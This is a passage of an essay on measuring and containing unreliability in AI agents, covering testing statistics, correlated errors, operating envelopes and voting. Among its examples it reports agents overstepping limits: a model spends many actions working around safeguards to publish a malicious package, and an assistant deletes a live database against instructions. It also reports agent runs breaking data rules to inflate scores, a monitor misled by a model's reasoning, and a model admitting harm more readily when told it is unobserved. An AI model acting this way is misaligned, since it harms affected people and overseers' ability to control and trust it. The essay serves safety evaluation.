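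### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Some people would argue that unreliability needs no special attention because it is just a lack of skill, which developers are already working hard to fix. With perfect skill this must be true, because a model that succeeds on every run of every task is perfectly consistent. Even a 99% success rate on every task gives a consistency score of 0.96.

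Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability does not come automatically with capability, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very reliable on the range of tasks it suits. In their tests, accuracy improved greatly over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the objection concerns models with perfect accuracy, and the tested models were still far from it.

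A more reliable system can still produce more failures, because people change how they use a system as it improves. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and its owner responds by giving it 10,000 tasks a month instead of 1,000. Failures rise from 20 a month to 50. The owner is also likely to hand over harder and more important tasks and to check fewer of the results. METR's data are consistent with this, since agents still fail often at tasks near the limit of their ability, where people have the most reason to try them.

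Skill can also make a failure worse. A weaker model would probably have given up at a paywall, and one weaker than Mythos 5 could not have published a working malicious package. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks much of the improvement came from changes in its training exercises. If so, the developers had to work on the problem directly because greater skill alone would not have solved it.

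### Ten errors at once

The best argument for prioritising misaligned goals over unreliability is that some disasters require several failures at once, which a shared goal makes far more likely than independent errors do. Suppose a bank will release a very large payment only if ten AI agents approve it, and each wrongly approves a bad payment with probability 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten approve the same bad payment is (10⁻³)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Even with a trillion attempts a day, the first success would take about 10¹⁸ days on average, far longer than the age of the universe. But if the agents share a goal that the payment would serve, they will all approve it, however rarely they make errors.

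Random errors are also no more likely to happen where safeguards are weak. An agent that approves a bad payment by accident, for example, is no more likely to do so when the auditor is away. A misaligned agent could wait until then, learn from failed attempts and choose each step to support the next. On this argument, layered safeguards should contain unreliable systems almost completely, but a capable misaligned system might get through every layer.

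The calculation is weak because it assumes that the agents' errors are independent. The ten agents may be copies of one model, and they all receive the same payment request. Suppose only one in a hundred of each agent's errors has a cause that affects all ten, such as a misleading invoice format. All ten will then fail together with a probability of at least 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 bad payments. The nine extra agents would make the bank about 100 times safer than a single agent would, instead of 10²⁷ times.

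In one of Anthropic's incidents, a shared cause led Opus 4.7 to attack the same real company in four separate runs of the same exercise. The runs had the same weights and instructions, and the exercise's fictional target had the same name as the company. The runs did not communicate, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the incidents. Different models can also share blind spots. The three that Kaddour and colleagues questioned, for example, mostly agreed on forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

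The same question arises within a single run. When the internal research model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if the same cause kept making it continue, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

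Copies of a model with the same blind spot will make the same mistake, so their correlated errors can defeat ten identical checks. These errors are much less likely to defeat ten different safeguards, each of which requires a different error at the right moment. Defeating those generally requires coordinated actions, chosen for their results.

Mythos 5 searched for gaps in safeguards over more than a thousand actions, although Anthropic found no evidence that it had any goal beyond the exercise. To register an account on PyPI, it tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number, and briefly tried to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. People who argue for putting goals first tend to contrast random errors with hidden aims, but this search came from an assigned task and a disregard for the task's limits.

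Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would not have flagged Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's statements about a simulation as true. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal anything, so a mistaken or biased argument can evidently mislead a monitor, just as a deliberate lie can.

Independent random errors are unlikely to cause a catastrophe that requires many different safeguards to fail, so for that danger it makes sense to give priority to a system's goals, including its willingness to ignore limits. But many serious harms do not require many errors. If one wrong action can delete a database or cut the power to a hospital, an unreliable agent with authority to take that action is dangerous whatever its goals are.

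### When a tendency looks like a glitch

Variation between runs can also make misalignment harder to recognise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model again had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions. Over five independent runs, the chance would have been 31%.

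A developer who sees one bad run among several good ones may well put it down to chance, especially if a second attempt goes smoothly, but the model may have a steady tendency that appears only on some runs. Mythos 5's behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. It did severe harm in about 80% of runs in Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, so the rate of nine in 43 is not a fixed property of the model.

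For the same reason, a behaviour can be very rare overall but common in particular circumstances. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, it found only the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs. But most of those transcripts probably came from runs in which the model had no opportunity to attack a real system. The rate among runs in which it did have the opportunity would be more useful, and Anthropic's recreation suggests that this rate could be very high for Mythos 5.

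A misaligned system could in principle exploit this by acting badly so rarely that people dismissed each case as a glitch. Anthropic found no sign of this, but found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The difference is modest, and many things can influence how a model answers a question about itself. But it is a reason not to rely on a model's own account when deciding whether a rare bad action was an accident.

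## Testing a system whose answers vary

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, one test of that input is enough. If an agent's results vary, a single success or failure shows only that the outcome is possible. Testers therefore have to estimate how often the system fails and how certain that estimate is.

A failure rate can be fairly stable even when individual outputs are not. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had three open-weight models write C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks, three times each at temperature 1. The programs differed each time, but the share with a memory or arithmetic error when run changed by at most 1.8 percentage points for any model. About 9% of the models' programs had such an error, compared with 2.6% of programs by people. A buyer can't use these figures to judge whether a particular program is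 safe, but can plan for about one faulty program in eleven.

### The margin of error

The standard error of a success rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For n independent results with a success rate of p, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of tests, the true pass rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many tasks.

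Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score. The formula for the standard error treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set, which makes sense because an owner mostly cares about tasks that were not in the test. It also assumes that results are independent, which they are not if tasks come in groups, as in the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the groups raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

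Repeated runs of one task also form a group. With n tasks and K runs of each, the square of the standard error is

(between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n

Between-task variance measures how much the chance of success, p, differs from one task to another. Within-task variance measures how much runs of the same task differ, and is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. Running each task more times reduces only the within-task part. In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each task twice reduces the total variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

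Ignoring how answers are grouped by question can make a result look far more precise than it is. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 with web search 50 research questions, 64 times each, and it was right 77% of the time. One formula in their paper treats all 3,200 answers as independent, which would give a margin of error of 1.5 points either way. They report a margin of about 8.5 points, which matches the correct formula for 50 questions.

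It is usually better to spread a fixed number of runs over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if between-task variance is five times within-task variance, 400 runs give a 68% lower standard error when divided among 100 tasks than among ten. But a tester who runs every task only once cannot tell the two kinds of variance apart, so learns nothing about consistency.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steadier scores, unless the system will also run at zero in use, because it changes what the test measures. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero, in the same harness. Its scores varied as much from run to run at zero as they did at 1.

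### Hard tasks or erratic runs

The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the intraclass correlation coefficient to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 80%. Agent A has the same chance of success on every task, so it scores 0, while agent B always gets the same result when it repeats a task, so it scores 1.

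Mustahsan and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5 on GAIA's hardest questions. GPT-4o's correlation means that about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

Intraclass correlation is easy to misread because it depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every task has an intraclass correlation of 0, although its runs rarely differ. Something similar happened with the 50 research questions. The table compares two models with web search, and the within-task figures can be derived from the other results.

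| Model | Accuracy | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

GPT-5 was somewhat less consistent, but its intraclass correlation fell mostly because between-task variance halved. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation improves too. That rule would penalize a model for doing well on all the questions. Within-task variance measures consistency more directly, and the Princeton researchers' outcome consistency score depends only on it.

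### How many runs a comparison needs

Most published scores for coding agents come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 500 software problems ten times in each of 12 setups, which combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across setups. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, which could easily come from one lucky run.

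Before comparing two agents, a tester can work out how many runs would reveal a real difference. This is called power analysis. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of runs needed for each agent is then about

16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

The standard deviation in a typical setup was 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. With 500 problems in the benchmark, 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per agent. Detecting a one-point difference would take 8 runs in the steadiest setup and 51 in the most variable.

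These figures may be too high for today's best agents. The strongest model in the study solved about 64% of the problems in its better harness, and an agent that solves nearly all of them has less room to vary. The figures also apply only to differences on those 500 problems. To show that one agent is better at such problems in general, the tester also has to account for variance between tasks.

Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison less noisy, because the tester can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task, so a task that is hard for both adds little noise. In Miller's example, the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and Miller puts the reduction in variance at a third. That seems to be an arithmetic slip, since the paper's own formula gives a half. With the corrected figure, detecting a three-point difference would take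 about 730 questions rather than the 969 Miller calculates, if within-task variance is negligible.

### One job, 52 times

A company that uses an agent for one job needs to know how much the results of that job vary. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agent had not seen. The score was the chance the program rated a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

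The researchers combined three harnesses with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746. This gap of about 0.010 was slightly smaller than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing, 0.011.

Comparing three runs of each harness was therefore a poor way to choose between two harnesses on the same model. It favoured the weaker harness 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that a reliable comparison would take 39 to 113 runs of each harness, depending on the model. Even switching to a larger model, which clearly raised the average score, appeared to make results worse 28% of the time when they compared one run of each model.

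Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data. In five, the agent trained its program on labelled flights that it was allowed to use only for checking. In the other five, the program used statistics from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changes the differences between the pairings' averages, so a table of averages would not reveal the problem.

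A few runs probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. At a rate of ten violations in 312 runs, someone who ran the job three times would have a 91% chance of seeing none. With ten runs, the chance of at least one violation is about 28%. If one occurred, an owner who kept the highest-scoring result would probably keep the one that broke the rules.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting any result that breaks the rules, then choosing the best of the rest. With three attempts, this raised the typical score by 0.008, nearly the gap between the best and worst pairings. A few runs can therefore be enough to get a better program, even though they are too few to rank the agents. But they devised this policy after seeing the scores, and the study covers only one task. The programs also kept only a third of their improvement when tested on flights from the following year.

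### Single safety tests

Larsen used the repeated refusal tests described earlier to check how far a single answer can be trusted. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, the figure fell to 90.3%, and taking the majority of three answers raised it only to 94.8%. When Larsen pooled all four temperatures, a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time.

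These figures are slightly optimistic because the single answer was included in the set used to determine the majority. A majority is also a questionable standard for safety. If a model complies with a dangerous request two times in five, the majority label is a refusal, but a user who keeps asking will soon get a harmful answer. For serious harms, testers need to estimate how often the model complies.

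### What a clean record proves

The chance that a system passes all n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the failure rate. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the system would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

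If a system completes 300 test runs without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. Even a service that failed only once in a million requests would fail about ten times a day if it handled ten million requests daily.

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million to support the same claim. Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about ten million runs.

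This many runs is affordable for short chatbot answers but often too expensive for agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, with the same model and at list prices, their job would cost $0.08 a run in one harness and $1.86 in another. Three million runs would cost between $240,000 and $5.6 million.

Testing also depends on recognising failures. If the model that judges the outputs misses half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 outputs, three million perfect runs will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

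The runs also have to be independent samples of the requests the system will get in use. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 different prompts 3,000 times each and sees no failure. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, and the tester has only checked 1,000 prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.3%, rather than the one in a million that three million independent runs would give.

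### From one attempt to many

A failure rate for single attempts can also be misleading if someone can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent can set up its own computing infrastructure. Complete successes are rare, so testers often split the task into milestones and start the agent at each one in turn. In these tests, success is the bad outcome, and a clean record means the agent never passed a milestone.

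What a test record proves depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs four successes in 100 attempts, and the chance is about 1.8%.

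Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse a record of ten failed attempts at each of four milestones. They calculate, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1% if each failure erases all progress, but only ten if it keeps its progress. Agents that save their work in files are closer to the second case, so a short record with no successes is weak evidence of what they could do with more attempts.

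### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on requests that are likely to fail. Kim and colleagues did this with school maths problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. A model failed a version if the most common of its several answers was wrong. The failures were very unevenly spread. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

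Their method starts by testing random versions, notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, and then tests those more often, repeating this several times. To correct for the uneven sampling, the final estimate weights each failure by the version's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test. If a version makes up one in 1,000 normal requests but half of the test, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure. Some ordinary random sampling continues throughout so that the other versions still get tested.

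In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision, though in another case the reduction was less than fourfold. It also revealed differences that ordinary benchmarks do not show. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

The method can learn only from observed failures, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare. It is therefore better at measuring a known weakness than at finding an unknown one. It also requires a list of everything that can vary in a request, which is easy to write for a maths problem but not for ordinary conversation.

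Other methods look for rare failures while the model is still generating an answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside the network to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and use more of the available compute to continue those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For instance, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, which a tester can estimate with a modest number of samples.

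### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may want to know about failures that did not occur in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a test much smaller than the planned use. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, which is more informative than a simple pass.

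Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will probably include worse ones. The method estimates how much worse using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
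2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these points, and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter when there are many more prompts.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of 0.0001, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.01. Then −ln p has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 0.1, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.32. Evaluators could then use a test of 1,000 prompts, in which the model probably never misbehaved, to predict that the worst prompt in 100,000 elicits the misbehaviour about a third of the time.

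Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

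The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of those forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relied on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled. One reason for the large errors is that each line is based on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a quite different slope.

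For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the token probabilities, without generating any answers. This is fast but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast whether standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The errors were small, but these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

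The method assumes prompts in use will resemble those in the test. That is doubtful when people are trying to get round a model's safeguards, because they change their prompts after seeing what fails. It also assumes the test is large enough for the line to have become straight. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

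### The limits of counting failures

Engineers met the same problem with ordinary software decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n formula, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to about 340 years.

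Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid such enormous amounts of testing. They found that two possible shortcuts didn't work at these levels: extending the trend in the failure rate as programmers fixed bugs, and having separate teams write several versions of a program on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that often no one could demonstrate that software met the most demanding requirements, even if it did. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability levels that engineers could justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

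Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a chatbot answers in seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company could collect three million short answers. Long agent tasks have much less of this advantage. If each run takes ten hours, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 30,000 hours.

The count also applies only to the system that produced it. Programmers can sometimes show that changing one part of an ordinary program leaves another part unaffected. This is rarely possible with a language model, because every answer depends on the same weights and retraining adjusts them throughout. A record of three million clean runs cannot simply carry over to an updated model. The tester could run the new version 3,000 times to look for a large change, but a clean result would only rule out failure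 rates above one in 1,000. Customers of a hosted service may not know when to restart testing, since the provider can change the model without changing its name.

A change in use has the same effect, even if the model does not change. Suppose an agent never fails on requests in English but fails on 1% of requests in Portuguese. If one test request in 10,000 is in Portuguese, its overall failure rate in testing is one in a million. If its owner then opens a branch in Brazil and half the requests are in Portuguese, the rate rises to one in 200. Someone looking for weaknesses could raise it further by sending only the kind of request that fails.

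Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the belief that test results carry over to actual use, and point out that the test itself does not check it. Their proof requires that the agent's chance of success at each step never exceed the chance measured in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learned from a failed attempt, or got help from its user, could break that condition. Repeating the original test would not reveal this, because the agent would start each run without the lesson or the help.

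## Limiting harm in operation and reconstructing failures

Testing can put an upper limit on how often an agent fails, but that limit is rarely close to zero. An owner who uses the agent has to assume that it will sometimes fail, and set up the surrounding system so that a failure does little damage. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's work on accidents to AI, and argues that engineers should expect models to fail and concentrate on whether the safeguards around them work.

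### Operating envelopes

An operating envelope is a set of limits, enforced by simple, separate software, that a system must stay within whatever its AI component recommends. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google used one when it let an AI system control the cooling of several data centres. Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least energy while staying within a list of safety limits. It sent them to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. If the AI system broke a limit, the controls moved smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time.

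The local control system would reject a dangerous setting whatever had caused it. Engineers can also test it like any other software, because its rules are fixed. An envelope limits the damage even when nobody knows the failure rate. If a shop's payment software blocks any refund above £100 and stops all refunds after £5,000 in a day, a refund agent cannot pay out more than £5,000 a day, however it behaves.

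Restricting a system's operating range sacrifices some performance. Google kept its system to a narrower range of settings than might have been most efficient, but still reported average energy savings of about 30%.

An envelope does not prevent harmful actions within its limits, such as a £40 refund to the wrong customer. It also suits some jobs better than others, since engineers know the safe temperature range of a server room, but there is no simple rule for deciding whether an email is misleading.

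### Checking an action before it takes effect

Some checks are ordinary programs that examine one action at a time. A shop's software can refuse a refund larger than the original payment, or run tests on an agent's code before installing it. These checks catch the errors their programmers anticipated.

Another approach is to have two systems do the same job and compare their results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to fly on and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed.

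Neither design requires working out which program is right, but both need a safe state to fall back on. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one may have no such state. Agents' wording and steps vary even when nothing is wrong, so it makes more sense to compare the changes they propose to the database.

A comparison misses any error that both systems make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

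p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. In the worst case, the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, so both accept 5% and comparing them catches none of the better model's errors.

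### Confirmation, rollback and handover

A person should approve any action that cannot be undone, and the software that carries out the action has to enforce this. If the only safeguard is an instruction telling the agent to ask, the agent will act without approval in any run where it overlooks that instruction. Replit's assistant deleted a live database against instructions, but it could not have done so if the database itself had required a person's approval.

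Confirmation fails when people approve requests without reading them. Dobbe cites a warning that human oversight can turn into "rubber stamping", with frontline staff taking the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, American investigators found that the design of Tesla's driving system had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Someone who gets 200 requests a day, 199 of them harmless, will probably stop reading them closely. It is better to ask rarely, and to show the real effect of the action, such as the number of records it will delete, rather than the agent's summary, which could contain the same mistake as the action.

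Owners can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. A payment system can hold refunds for an hour before sending them, and a database can hide deleted records for a month before erasing them. Rollback can't recall an email that someone has already read, but it can repair errors that every earlier check missed if somebody notices them in time. If an agent corrupts a customer list and nobody notices for two weeks, restoring the backup also loses two weeks of correct entries.

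A system can also hand over to a person or to simpler software when its confidence is low. Google's cooling system discarded any action it estimated to be too uncertain. These safeguards catch only failures preceded by low confidence, and agents' confidence is often a poor guide to which runs will fail.

The handover may also come too late. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers a proposal that agents should respond first to faults in computer systems and call an engineer only when they are stuck. Hochstein predicts that one day the agents will try to fix a fault they can't handle and make it worse. The engineer would then have to untangle the original fault and the failed repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Limiting the number of repair attempts and suspending the agents' permissions when a person takes over would reduce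 the danger.

### Majority voting

Redundancy means having several components do the same job so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose three runs of an agent each decide whether a refund is due, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

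But some errors may have a cause that affects every run, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy. The table keeps each run's error rate at 10% and varies the share of those errors with a common cause.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Majority of 3 runs wrong | Majority of 11 runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| One fifth | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

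Voting across more runs can remove independent errors but not shared ones. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and half of those errors have a common cause, no number of runs can bring the error rate below 5%. On a hard task, voting can even raise the error rate. If each run is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will be wrong about 65% of the time.

Voting also works only on proposed actions. Three agents that each paid the refund would pay it three times.

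### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Before language models, engineers hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write programs from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities, without discussing the work with each other, write a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

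Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment, puts the expected number of tests with shared failures at 127 if the programs had failed independently.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The programmers seem to have made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

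Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

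Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. However, the expected number of shared failures implies that groups of three independent programs would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs, so most of the gain seems to have come from outvoting that program.

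### Errors that language models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

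Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

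k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the test included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers.

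Maths problems have clearer answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Voting among these models could not solve those problems, because none gave the right answer. This estimate rests on few cases, and the result also depends on the test's format. On a multiple-choice science test, Chen found no question that every model got wrong, perhaps because some models guessed correctly. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on the same 12.7%.

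Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. They studied 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depended on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation, and accuracy varied widely between pairs.

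A different kind of check may therefore be more useful than another model's opinion. For example, software can check a refund against the original payment in the shop's accounts. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers study how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently.

### What to record

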